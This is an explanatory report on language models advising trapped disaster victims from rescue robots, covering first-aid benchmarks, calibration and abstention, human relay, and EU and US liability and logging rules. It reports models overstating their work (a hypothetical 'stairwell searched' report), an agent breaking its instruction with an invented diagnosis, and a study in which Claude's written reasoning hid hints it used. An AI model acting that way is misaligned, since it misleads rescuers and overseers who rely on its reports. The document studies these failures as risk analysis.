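Salvi and colleagues built a model with 2 billion parameters that runs on a phone without a connection, which makes it a fair stand-in for a model on a robot that has lost its network connection. They trained it on first-aid questions and answers, then tested several versions on 41 new questions. Four large language models scored the replies from 0 to 5 against answers based on guidelines for Australia and New Zealand. A 5 meant a complete procedure that a layperson could follow alone.

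| Version | Average score | Replies at least one judge flagged as dangerous, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.26 | 16 |
| Trained on first aid | 2.34 | 9 |
| Trained, with a check of its own answers | 2.32 | 9 |
| Trained, with a similar example to consult | 2.51 | 8 |

A medical professional scored 40 of the replies without knowing which version had produced them, and the average scores were close to the judges'. The best version never received a 5, and 13% of its scores were 0 or 1, the scores for wrong or dangerous replies.

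One question described a forearm wound that was bleeding just as fast after ten minutes of firm pressure. The trained model recommended another 10 to 20 minutes of pressure and never mentioned a tourniquet. It also recommended starting CPR immediately on a conscious adult who was choking. Gaps in the training material may explain some of this, since only 5 of the 4,441 answers in that material mentioned a tourniquet.

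Guidelines for choking also differ between countries. The training answers mentioned abdominal thrusts 41 times and chest thrusts once. Abdominal thrusts are standard first aid in the United States, but the scoring rules classed them as dangerous because the Australian and New Zealand guidelines recommend back blows and then chest thrusts. A model that mixes countries' guidelines can therefore give advice that local medics consider wrong.

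Larger models do better. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, West, Edwards and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five written emergencies, three times each. Both models recognised every emergency and correctly identified when to call for professional help. Claude scored 2.0 out of 2 for the accuracy of its first-aid advice, and GPT-4o scored 1.5, partly because it left out naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Claude had written the first drafts of the emergencies, which may have helped it. Both models are now old, and the best current ones are probably better at first aid. But those models run in data centres, so a robot without a connection may have to rely on a much smaller model.

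The evidence on emergency call lines is thin and mostly old. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a review, describes a test in which Microsoft's former Bing chatbot played a call handler guiding a bystander through CPR. When the bystander wasn't sure whether the victim was breathing, the chatbot failed to ask for the address in 5 of 10 runs. In another test of the Bing chatbot, on first aid for heart attacks, 5 of 20 replies for the United States and 9 of 20 for India contained incorrect advice. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but the missing address is still a useful warning, because a chatbot can give sound medical advice without finding out where to send help.

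### Judging how urgent a problem is

Many people ask language models whether a symptom can wait. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on such questions. Its 914 cases came from online forums, patient messages, chatbot conversations and written scenarios, and 20 emergency physicians judged most of them. The four levels of urgency ran from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department now". The right level was clear in 527 cases, and half of these were emergencies.

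Each model dealt with every case twice. First it chose one of the four levels. Then it replied freely, as it would to a patient, and another model judged how urgent the reply made the problem sound. The results for three leading models of early 2026 were:

| | Too low when choosing a level | Too low in conversation | Too high when choosing a level | Too high in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
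| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 6.8% |

All twelve models understated urgency more often in conversation. In emergencies, they often began with a mild suggestion, such as contacting a doctor, and gave the reasons for going to hospital only later. A patient reading a screen might still get to the end, but a victim listening to a robot over noise may hear only the first sentence. The software could therefore have the model choose an urgency level before it speaks, alert the operator if the level is high, and put the urgent instruction first.

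People without medical training may not notice when an answer is poor. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions like those patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, but the laypeople rated all three favourably and similarly. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The lay sample was small, and most were young Europeans with time to read, but a frightened person is unlikely to be a better judge.

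### A voice agent in an emergency department

Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, come closest to testing a machine that speaks to people in distress. Their software talked with 55 older patients in an emergency department about what mattered to them if their health got worse. It used a speech recogniser, a language model with 7 billion parameters and an artificial voice, all running locally, as a rescue system might. The conversations averaged four and a half minutes, and a research staff member stayed in the room.

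Forty-nine patients finished the conversation. They rated how well they felt heard and understood on a five-point scale, giving the software 4.25 and their doctors 4.49, a difference that could be due to chance.

The failures are more relevant to rescue. The model's instructions prohibited any statement about diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, and the developers had trained it for this one kind of conversation. The model still invented a diagnostic statement for one patient, and in two other conversations it got stuck repeating a question. The researchers traced these faults to the way the software stored the earlier part of the conversation. After fixing it, they saw no more faults in about 32 conversations, but that is too few to rule out a serious problem. A fault that affects 9% of conversations would have about a one in 20 chance of not appearing in 32 of them.

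When some patients became tearful, the software replied with phrases such as "I completely understand". Doctors learn to avoid saying this because they haven't lived through what the patient has, and "I can only imagine" is safer. "I completely understand" would sound even worse coming from a robot to someone trapped beneath a building.

### What beating doctors on simulated cases means

There is also strong evidence of medical ability in AI systems. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of the system MAI-DxO. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working alone found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more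 typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) covers another study in *Science*, which included actual emergency patients in Boston, not only simulations. A reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors at several points between a patient's arrival and admission to hospital. We therefore can't assume that a medic's judgment is always better than a model's.

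But these systems had information that nobody can get under rubble. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how MAI-DxO selects questions about the patient's history and relevant parts of the physical examination, then orders tests and revises its ideas as the results arrive. In a simulation, those results are available on request. At the stairwell, the robot can't take blood to measure the woman's potassium, feel for a pulse in her foot or see past the beam. It can learn most of her history only from what she says, while she is in pain, through noise and a speech recogniser.

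The task is different too. MAI-DxO's advantage was greatest in rare and puzzling illnesses, whereas any emergency doctor would suspect crush syndrome in someone pinned for hours. The difficult decision is what that person should do in the next five minutes with no equipment, and the study didn't measure treatment quality or patient outcomes. In a hospital, a doctor or nurse also usually sees a wrong diagnosis before it affects the patient. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should show how well the system works when people answer for themselves, though still in a hospital.

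MAI-DxO could be very useful to the medic at the command post, who can give it the robot's measurements and reject suggestions that make no sense on site. The results support letting a model instruct the victim directly less strongly.

### Whether models know when they are wrong

An unreliable adviser is less dangerous if it knows when to stay silent. Calibration is the agreement between how sure a system says it is and how often it is right. To measure it, researchers put answers with similar stated confidence into groups and compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

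calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |stated confidence − share right|

As an invented example, suppose a model answers 100 questions from victims:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points. But the model is overconfident by 15 points in the answers it seems surest of. A system that speaks only when it is confident will give those answers, so its error will be larger than the average.

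A low calibration error isn't enough. A model that claims 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

None of the medical studies above reports a calibration error for first-aid advice, but indirect evidence suggests that models often sound surer than they should. Linzmayer and colleagues asked each model five times about each of 217 cases on which physicians disagreed about urgency, then compared the spread of its answers with that of the physicians' judgments. No model matched the physicians closely, and the models' answers generally varied less. A victim who received a single reply would have no hint that doctors might disagree.

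Models can also be confident too early. In *EMSDialog*, Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) studied models that follow a conversation between medics, a patient and bystanders, and update their diagnosis after each remark. In a cardiac arrest scenario, models from the Qwen3 family made wrong guesses with high confidence when there was little evidence, then kept switching to other diagnoses. This is a risk when a machine speaks to victims, because they may act on the first guess before the model corrects it. Training on thousands of artificial emergency conversations made the models' predictions more accurate and more stable.

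Small models may be particularly bad at checking their own answers. In one version of HandsOnAid, the model reviewed each answer and replaced any it judged unsafe with a fixed message. The number of replies that all four judges considered dangerous fell from four to two, but the number that at least one judge flagged stayed at nine.

A model may nevertheless describe uncertainty well when someone asks it to. Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' conflicting ratings and asked it to explain why they disagreed. A physician who reviewed 20 of the hardest cases rated every explanation at least 4 out of 5. A rescue system could ask the model which missing fact would change its advice before letting it answer. For the woman, this should lead to a question about how long her leg has been trapped.

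A rescue service would have to measure calibration itself by having volunteers ask questions in noisy exercises and doctors mark the answers. If only about 80% of the answers given with a stated confidence of 95% were right, a hundred such answers would be enough to reveal the gap. Distinguishing 93% accuracy from 95% would take well over a thousand.

### When answering is better than holding back

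How sure a system needs to be depends on what is at stake. Let B be the benefit to the victim if the answer is right, H the harm if it is wrong and C the cost of withholding it. If the chance of being right is p, the expected value of answering is

pB − (1 − p)H

and the value of withholding is −C. Answering is better when

pB − (1 − p)H > −C

which rearranges to

p > (H − C) / (B + H)

Suppose a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, so H = 9B. If withholding an answer does no harm, perhaps because a medic can reply within seconds, the model should answer only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right. If withholding does 4B of harm, because the victim is getting worse and nobody else can help, the threshold falls to 50%.

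Now take a model that reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time. Its answer is worth 0.8B − 0.2 × 9B = −B on average:

| Cost of withholding | Threshold | Value of answering | Value of withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | −B | 0 | Stay silent |
| 4B | 50% | −B | −4B | Answer |

If the software treats the 95% as accurate, it will answer in both situations. When withholding an answer does no harm, answering is a mistake because the true probability, 80%, is below the threshold. When withholding does harm equal to 4B, the overconfidence doesn't change the choice, since 80% and 95% are both above the 50% threshold. Calibration therefore matters most when the threshold is high, which is also when a safer alternative is available.

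The result depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice to release a crushed leg may kill, so H might be 50B instead of 9B. Even if the harm from silence, C, is 4B, the threshold is then 46/51, or about 90%, and the model should again stay silent. C can also be larger than H. Someone whose heart has stopped will die without CPR, so imperfect instructions to a bystander can hardly make things worse, and the model should give them however unsure it is.

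The calculation can justify using even a weak model. About 58% of the scores for the best version of HandsOnAid were 3 or 4, 29% were 2 (a generic or incomplete reply), and 13% were 0 or 1. If we treat these shares as the chances of a helpful reply, a useless one that leaves the victim no better off than silence, and a harmful one, then with H = 9B, answering is better than silence once the loss from silence exceeds about 0.9B. This is a rough guide because a reply that scores 3 can still miss an important step, and the model did worse on life-threatening questions than on others.

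Nobody can measure B, H and C precisely, and a model shouldn't invent them during a conversation. Doctors can set rough values in advance for each kind of question, such as whether to move, how to stop bleeding and when help will come. The command post can then change the cost of withholding an answer as medics become free or a fire spreads. Instead of answering or withholding, the model can often ask a short question, which takes a few seconds but may raise the chance of a right answer.

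### Approved scripts

The simplest way to stop a model from inventing advice is to have it choose from messages that doctors have written. The model interprets the victim's question, which language models do well, but it cannot change the wording of the reply. For a trapped limb, the robot might play: "Please keep your leg still. Don't pull it out unless fire or water is reaching you. How long has it been trapped?"

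The model can still choose the wrong script. If it interprets "my leg is stuck" as a stiff knee, the woman will hear an approved message about the wrong problem. Scripts also can't cover every situation, and a fallback message for the rest can be dangerous too. In HandsOnAid, the fixed message for unsafe answers advises against moving the person or letting them eat, drink or take medicine, and asks the user to check that they are still breathing and responding. That advice suits the woman under the beam, but someone bleeding severely or caught in rising water could die if the user did nothing more.

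Approved text can also contain mistakes. Salvi and colleagues revised their 41 reference answers after a medical professional reviewed them. The same person then rated the revised set 4.0 out of 5 for both accuracy and safety. Several doctors should check rescue scripts and try them on people who are cold, frightened or hard of hearing.

### Retrieval from protocols

Retrieval covers more questions than scripts do. Software searches the service's medical protocols for the passage closest to the victim's question and gives both to the model. Doctors can update the protocols without retraining the model, and the operator can see which passage an answer came from.

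The HandsOnAid results are a reason to expect only modest gains from retrieval. Retrieval raised the trained model's average score by 0.17 points, which could be due to chance. Scores rose by 1.25 to 1.75 points on four questions and fell by 0.75 to 1 point on four others, depending on whether the retrieved example followed the guidelines. The software searched the model's training examples rather than official protocols, so a well-edited collection would probably help more.

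Even with good protocols, the robot could give wrong advice. As with the robots' memories, a search returns the closest passage even when nothing fits. If the woman asks "Should I pull my leg out?" without using the word "crushed", the search might return advice on a broken leg. The model may also shorten a passage and drop the condition that makes it safe, such as a time limit for removing a weight. For dangerous actions, the robot should read out the approved text word for word.

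### Abstention

A system can decline to answer when its chance of being right is below the threshold, but overconfidence undermines this remedy. If withholding an answer does no harm, the threshold is 90%, so the model in the calibration example declines the 40 questions where it is 60% sure and answers the 60 where it is 95% sure. It gets 48 right and 12 wrong, for a total value of 48B − 12 × 9B = −60B, which is worse for the victims than if it had answered no questions.

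The service could use results from its exercises to correct the model's stated confidence, so that the software treats 95% as 80%. The model would then decline all 100 questions, and the service would know that the model isn't good enough for this kind of question while medics are available. But a correction based on clear speech from healthy volunteers may be wrong for an injured person in the dark.

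A robot can also abstain too often. If each withheld answer has a value of −4B, declining all 100 questions has a total value of −400B, while answering them all has a total value of −180B. A fixed threshold for abstaining would therefore be wrong for at least some victims.

When the robot declines to answer a question, it should never just stay silent, because the victim can't tell a careful refusal from a broken loudspeaker. It should say what it doesn't know, what she can safely do meanwhile and whom it is asking. It should also send the question to the operator at once, so that someone at the command post can answer her.

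### Human relay

A medic can notice what the woman leaves out, ask how long the leg has been trapped and take responsibility for a difficult choice. The model should normally relay questions about moving, treatment and death to a human. Withholding an answer then does less harm, because the model can wait for the medic instead of guessing.

Its main weakness is the shortage of medics. Suppose ten victims each ask a medical question every 20 minutes, and each answer takes a medic three minutes. That creates 30 minutes of work every 20 minutes, so one medic would fall behind. Two medics would spend three quarters of their time answering, before any interruptions. The model can help by sorting the questions and handling routine ones with scripts, but if it understates urgency, the most important question may end up at the back of the queue, so a medic should be able to see every waiting question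 in the victim's own words.

The relay also depends on a working link and a shared language, and medics make mistakes too. If a model drafts their answers, some of the mistakes will come from the model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) collected 736 paired decisions from 46 physicians whose work includes assessing skin conditions. The model's answer or citations were wrong on some questions, which the invitation to take part hadn't mentioned. As the title indicates, the model improved the physicians' accuracy but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have.

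The physicians in that study were answering questions about skin conditions. A medic listening to a trapped person while nine others wait is under more pressure and may approve a fluent draft after a glance. For a question such as whether to pull out a trapped leg, it would be safer for the medic to listen to the victim and form a view before the software shows its suggestion.

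## Who is responsible for what the machine says and does

A medic who approves a model's draft after a glance is the last of several people who could have stopped a wrong answer. The operator and the incident commander make decisions during the rescue. Before the rescue, the agency (here the fire service) chose the system and trained its staff. An integrator built the system from robots, a speech recogniser and a language model, and a model supplier trained the model. Each party's responsibility depends largely on what they knew and what they could still have changed.

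### An occupied stairwell reported as clear

Suppose the commander relies on the report "East stairwell searched, nobody found," so rescuers reach the woman under the stairwell two hours later than they could have, and she loses her leg because of the delay.

The operator passed on the sentence without opening the video, which would have shown the dust. That was careless if the operator had a minute to spare and knew that the model sometimes overstates a search. It is much easier to excuse if three robots were reporting at once and the training had presented such answers as reliable. The commander heard a colleague on the radio and may not have known that a model wrote the sentence. Asking "Searched from where?" would have exposed the mistake, but sending the crew west was reasonable given what the commander knew.

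The integrator had a better chance to prevent the error, and had it months earlier. Its software stored the robot's position and could have calculated how little of the stairwell the camera covered. The agency could have discovered the fault by hiding volunteers in dusty stairwells during exercises. The model supplier knew that language models fill gaps in records, but it may not have known that anyone had put its model into a rescue system. It would bear more responsibility if it had promoted the model for emergency use or concealed tests that showed this kind of error.

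The integrator and the agency therefore bear the most responsibility. But if the screen had read "viewed from doorway only" and the operator had left those words out on the radio, most of the blame would move to the operator.

Compensation would cover only the harm from the two-hour delay, not the harm from the collapse. Doctors would have to estimate whether an earlier rescue would have saved the leg, which may be harder than proving that the software made a mistake.

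### A trapped woman told to move

Now suppose the model tells the woman to free herself, she pulls her leg out, and her kidneys fail. This time nobody intervened before she acted on the advice, perhaps because the operator was busy with another robot or the link was down. An operator who heard the advice and didn't interrupt would share responsibility, as would a commander who knew that no medic was listening and let the conversation continue.

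The main decision came earlier, when the agency allowed a model to answer medical questions without a medic. The agency may have had a good reason, since some victims would otherwise get no help. But its doctors could have written a fixed message for people with trapped limbs. The integrator knew that the robot would meet people under rubble and could have made the software ask how long the limb had been trapped. The model supplier's responsibility is more debatable, because the same advice would have been right for many people in a damaged building.

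The woman did nothing wrong by following an instruction from a fire service robot. She couldn't check the instruction, and the agency wanted victims to cooperate.

### How the AI Act classes these systems

The EU's AI Act gives duties to providers and deployers but doesn't decide who compensates her. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its authority. Here the integrator is the provider and the fire service is the deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a public authority that builds its own system is also a provider. Employees who act under their organisation's instructions and control don't count as separate deployers, so the operator would not normally have personal duties as a deployer.

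Most of the Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services, set dispatch priorities or triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, include an example very close to a rescue robot team. A commander's system gathers data from responders, autonomous robots and drones, and shows casualties' locations and body temperatures. The Commission would exempt this system from the high-risk requirements because it only presents facts in a structured way. The exemption would not cover a system that evaluated those facts to decide who needs help first.

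A language model makes this boundary hard to apply. In the report "East stairwell searched, nobody found", the word "searched" is a judgement presented as a fact, and the commander uses it to decide where to send a crew. An integrator could argue that its system only reports, and a regulator could reply that the report effectively sets priorities. The draft doesn't settle which reading is correct.

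An integrator can't avoid the high-risk class simply by having a person approve every decision, because the class depends on the system's intended purpose. It also can't avoid the class by dividing the work among several agents and having each judged alone, because the Commission treats them as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and EU data-protection law counts automated evaluation of someone's health as profiling.

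### Duties that start later

The high-risk duties were due in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates that matter for a rescue service are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI |
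| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules, for products that reach the market from this date |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for dispatch and triage systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and matching rules for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last row could matter most. If an integrator first sells a triage system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the system's design, the fire service may have until August 2030 to comply. The integrator could keep selling new units of the same model in the meantime. A fire service can avoid this gap by writing the future duties into its purchase contract.

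The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what the fire service will have to do as a deployer. The service must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also report serious incidents immediately, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk. Switching off the system during a rescue could cut off a victim's only contact, so the service needs a way to turn off the model and keep the human relay running.

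The fire service must also inform people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Article 26 has no exception for an unconscious casualty, who can't be informed at the time. The service could tell the person later, but the Act leaves the practical arrangements open.

### The duty to disclose the machine

The law already requires providers to design any system that talks to people, high-risk or not, so that those people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission's examples of such systems include voice assistants and humanoid robots. The notice must also meet accessibility requirements, and a spoken notice alone may not meet them for a deaf victim.

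There is an exception if it is obvious that the person is talking to a machine. According to TrustArc's summary of the final guidelines, the test is whether this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant, and circumspect" person, with special consideration for vulnerable people. According to RAPS, a professional body for medical regulation, the exception can cover some systems that only trained health professionals use, so it might cover a medic's diagnostic tool at the command post. It should not cover a robot that speaks to a victim in the dark in a natural-sounding voice, even if the victim might take comfort from believing it is human.

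The law exempts some systems that authorities use to detect or investigate crimes, but rescue is not one of the exempt uses. The duty to disclose is narrow, so a robot can comply by telling people that it is an AI, without telling them whether a medic is listening or how reliable its advice is.

### Suing over faulty software in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and older ones stay under the previous rules. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

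Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the needs of the people it is meant for and, if its purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to do so. Both factors would help a trapped victim's claim. The integrator can be liable for the whole product, including any language model it builds in. The model supplier can also be liable if its component was defective and made the product defective, but it has a defence if the fault lay in the integrator's design or instructions. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity, but an integrator that builds such a model into a commercial robot can still be liable if the model makes the robot defective.

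The directive also makes complex software easier to challenge. If the woman's claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions.

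An operator's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a court finds that the integrator's software was defective and that the operator carelessly approved its report, the victim can still claim full compensation from the integrator. Whether the integrator could recover a share from the fire service would depend on national law.

No ruling has settled whether bad advice from a language model counts as a product defect. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The newspaper is a weak comparison for an integrator to rely on, because the robot's software produced the sentence in response to the woman's situation, and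 the integrator built it to answer victims.

The directive is aimed at manufacturers and others who supply products, not at a fire service that only uses one. Even a service that builds its own system may fall outside it, because first use counts as "putting into service" only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. Claims against the service depend on national law. In Germany, for example, the state normally pays for an official's negligent breach of duty and can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The Commission proposed common EU rules for fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

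### Medical-device rules in the United States

US law regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or other conditions. Congress excluded some decision-support software in 2016. The exclusion covers only software that supports a health professional, lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on them, and doesn't analyse medical images or signals from sensors.

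A program that looks up a passage for a medic in a fire service's protocols could meet these conditions, but a triage robot that estimates breathing from radar and thermal images would not. A model that advises the woman directly would also fail to meet them, because she isn't a health professional. But software that doesn't qualify for the exclusion isn't automatically a device. Telling someone not to move a crushed leg sounds like treatment, while telling them which exit is open doesn't, and the same robot may do both in one sentence.

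Federal clearance would show that the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed the product for a stated use, not that it works for every use. A program cleared to help paramedics assess casualties in an ambulance might still be unsuitable for questioning people trapped under rubble.

### Negligence and immunity in the United States

To win a negligence claim, the woman would have to show that someone owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. Duty is often the hardest of these to prove against a public agency, because many states hold that fire and police services owe their duty to the public as a whole, not to any one person, unless they have formed a special relationship with that person.

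A conversation can create such a relationship. In *De Long v. County of Erie*, decided by New York's highest court in 1983, a woman called 911 because a burglar was breaking in. The call taker told her police would come right away but recorded the wrong address. She stayed in the house, and the intruder killed her. The court upheld the verdict against the authorities because she had relied on the promise. A robot that tells a trapped woman "The team knows where you are" makes a similar promise. If she stops banging on a pipe because of it, her lawyers could argue that the agency owed a duty to her personally. No court appears to have ruled on that argument in a case where a machine made the promise.

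Even where a duty exists, immunity may block the claim. Federal agencies aren't liable for certain decisions that involve judgement and public policy, and many states have similar rules. Choosing to buy robots instead of hiring more firefighters would probably qualify. A model's false report that a stairwell was searched is much harder to describe as a policy choice, but a commander's decision to act on that report may be protected. California also protects public rescue personnel and their employers from claims over emergency services unless they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. Legal protections for volunteers and other rescuers vary by state.

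These immunities exist so that rescuers can act quickly without fearing a lawsuit over every decision. They generally don't protect the company that sold the robot. The woman might therefore sue the integrator or model supplier even if the agency made the worse mistake.

US product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not agreed on when software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, but a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book weren't a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like technical tools. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about a companion chatbot's design to proceed, but not claims about its ideas or expression as such. A rescue robot's directions seem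 closer to a chart than to a mushroom book, and plaintiffs would likely argue this, but a court might not agree.

### What no rule addresses

As of December 2026, neither EU nor US federal law has a specific rule for a robot that advises a disaster victim. The rules on disclosure, medical devices, defective products and negligence each cover part of the problem. None specifies how often the advice must be right, which questions the robot must leave to a person, or what it should do when the medic loses contact with it.

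The gap is widest for advice that isn't medical. A model that directs people out by the north stairs may be neither triaging patients nor dispatching a crew, so nobody might have to test its advice beforehand under the EU's high-risk rules. In the EU, the model would still have to disclose that it is an AI, and a faulty product could still lead to a claim. The United States has no general federal duty to disclose that an AI is speaking. Some states have chatbot laws, but California's older one, for example, concerns bots that try to influence a purchase or a vote.

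A fire service can fill much of this gap itself by deciding which topics the model may discuss, naming the doctor who approved the medical messages, and recording who may switch off the automatic answers. A court could also judge the service's conduct against these decisions.

### What an investigation needs

After either failure, investigators have to reconstruct how a sound or camera image became an action. They need these records:

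| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Original audio, including what the loudspeaker played | What the victim said and was told |
| Transcript | Whether the recogniser changed the meaning |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Which system produced the answer |
| Retrieved evidence | Whether the model had the doorway image or only "persons detected: 0" |
| Proposed action or reply, word for word | What the model produced before anyone edited it |
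| Approval, with the screen as it appeared | Who agreed, and what they could see |
| Time of every step | What each person could have known |

The clocks used to timestamp the records must match. If the robot's clock is three minutes slow, an approval that came after a fire warning may seem to have come before it. The robot should also transmit its records whenever the link allows, because a robot that gave fatal advice may burn or be buried under rubble. A cloud supplier may retire the model within months, so the fire service should arrange for investigators to have access to the version the robot used.

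The AI Act will require much less detail. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that these events must be relevant to identifying risks or major changes to the system and to monitoring it in use. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. A rescue system's log could arguably comply without keeping the victim's voice.

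The time limits don't match either. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but an injured person generally has three years to bring a product claim, counted from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was liable. A rescue service that deletes everything after six months could destroy evidence that would support her claim or clear the service's operator. Rescue services should keep the full record of any rescue in which someone died or was seriously hurt.

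Even a complete log of inputs and outputs can't show why the model chose "searched". Billions of numbers inside the model produced the word, and nobody can yet read them as a reliable list of reasons. Asking the model to explain the choice afterwards only produces more plausible text. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text can be incomplete. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to choose its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but investigators shouldn't treat written reasoning as a reliable account of how a model reached its answer.

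They can learn more by repeating the request with one thing changed. If the model writes "searched" in 90 of 100 runs with the entry "persons detected: 0", and in 5 of 100 without it, the entry clearly influenced the answer. The test identifies a cause that the integrator can fix, but it can't prove what happened in the original run, because many models choose their words partly at random.

A log can show that the operator pressed "approve" after four seconds, but not whether the operator read the screen, trusted the system or was listening to a colleague shout. Investigators have to ask the operator, preferably before the operator sees the log, because seeing it could change what they remember.

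### Blaming the person who approved

An approval record makes the operator easy to blame because it includes a name and a time, while the integrator's design choices may be spread over thousands of files. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, a human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it.

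A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows that one person can carry most of the legal blame for a failure that also had causes in a company's design and supervision. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept changing its classification of her. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

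A rescue operator may have little chance of catching a system's errors. Suppose the system requires 60 approvals an hour, and checking each one properly against the video takes two minutes. The operator could check at most 30 in that hour, even without doing anything else. If errors are equally likely in all 60, at least half of the errors would, on average, escape a proper check. Blaming the operator for one of those would be unfair, and a replacement would face the same workload.

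Someone must still hold authority, because a robot team can't wait while five organisations discuss whether it should enter a burning corridor, and a victim's family shouldn't have to hear that nobody was in charge. Merritt and colleagues warn that controlling several drones as one system can leave it unclear who approved what. They want authorisation points that people can audit later and clear responsibility for high-stakes decisions. Some operators might approve actions more carelessly if they didn't expect to answer for them.

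The operator should have the authority to approve or stop an action, and should be held responsible for ignoring a clear warning. The agency should be responsible for making sure that approval is a real check. An investigator can test this by asking whether the operator had the relevant evidence, enough time, suitable training and permission to refuse. If any of these was missing, the operator's approval does little to establish who was at fault.

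The Article 26 requirements for competence, training, authority and support suggest the same conclusion, although they don't mention time. The agency could use its exercises to set a maximum number of approvals an hour, and have the software hold back less urgent requests that would exceed it.

### Recording someone who can't walk away

Recordings that could protect an operator may show the worst moments of a victim's life. A trapped woman might describe an old illness, beg for her husband or lose control of her bladder. Because she can't leave and may think that refusing to be recorded means refusing help, her "yes" would be weak evidence of free consent.

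EU data-protection law allows a rescue service to process personal data without consent to protect someone's life or to carry out a public duty set by law. Health data need an additional justification, such as medical care or, if the person can't consent, protecting their life. These grounds could cover sending a victim's voice to a medic, but they don't automatically cover keeping the recording for ten years or using it to train the integrator's next model. Once the victim is safe, the service should ask separately for permission to reuse the recording, and accept a refusal.

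The US rules are more scattered. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health providers that bill insurers electronically, which includes many ambulance services but not every fire department. Some states, including California, generally require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Public-records laws may let journalists or strangers request emergency recordings, with exceptions that vary by state.

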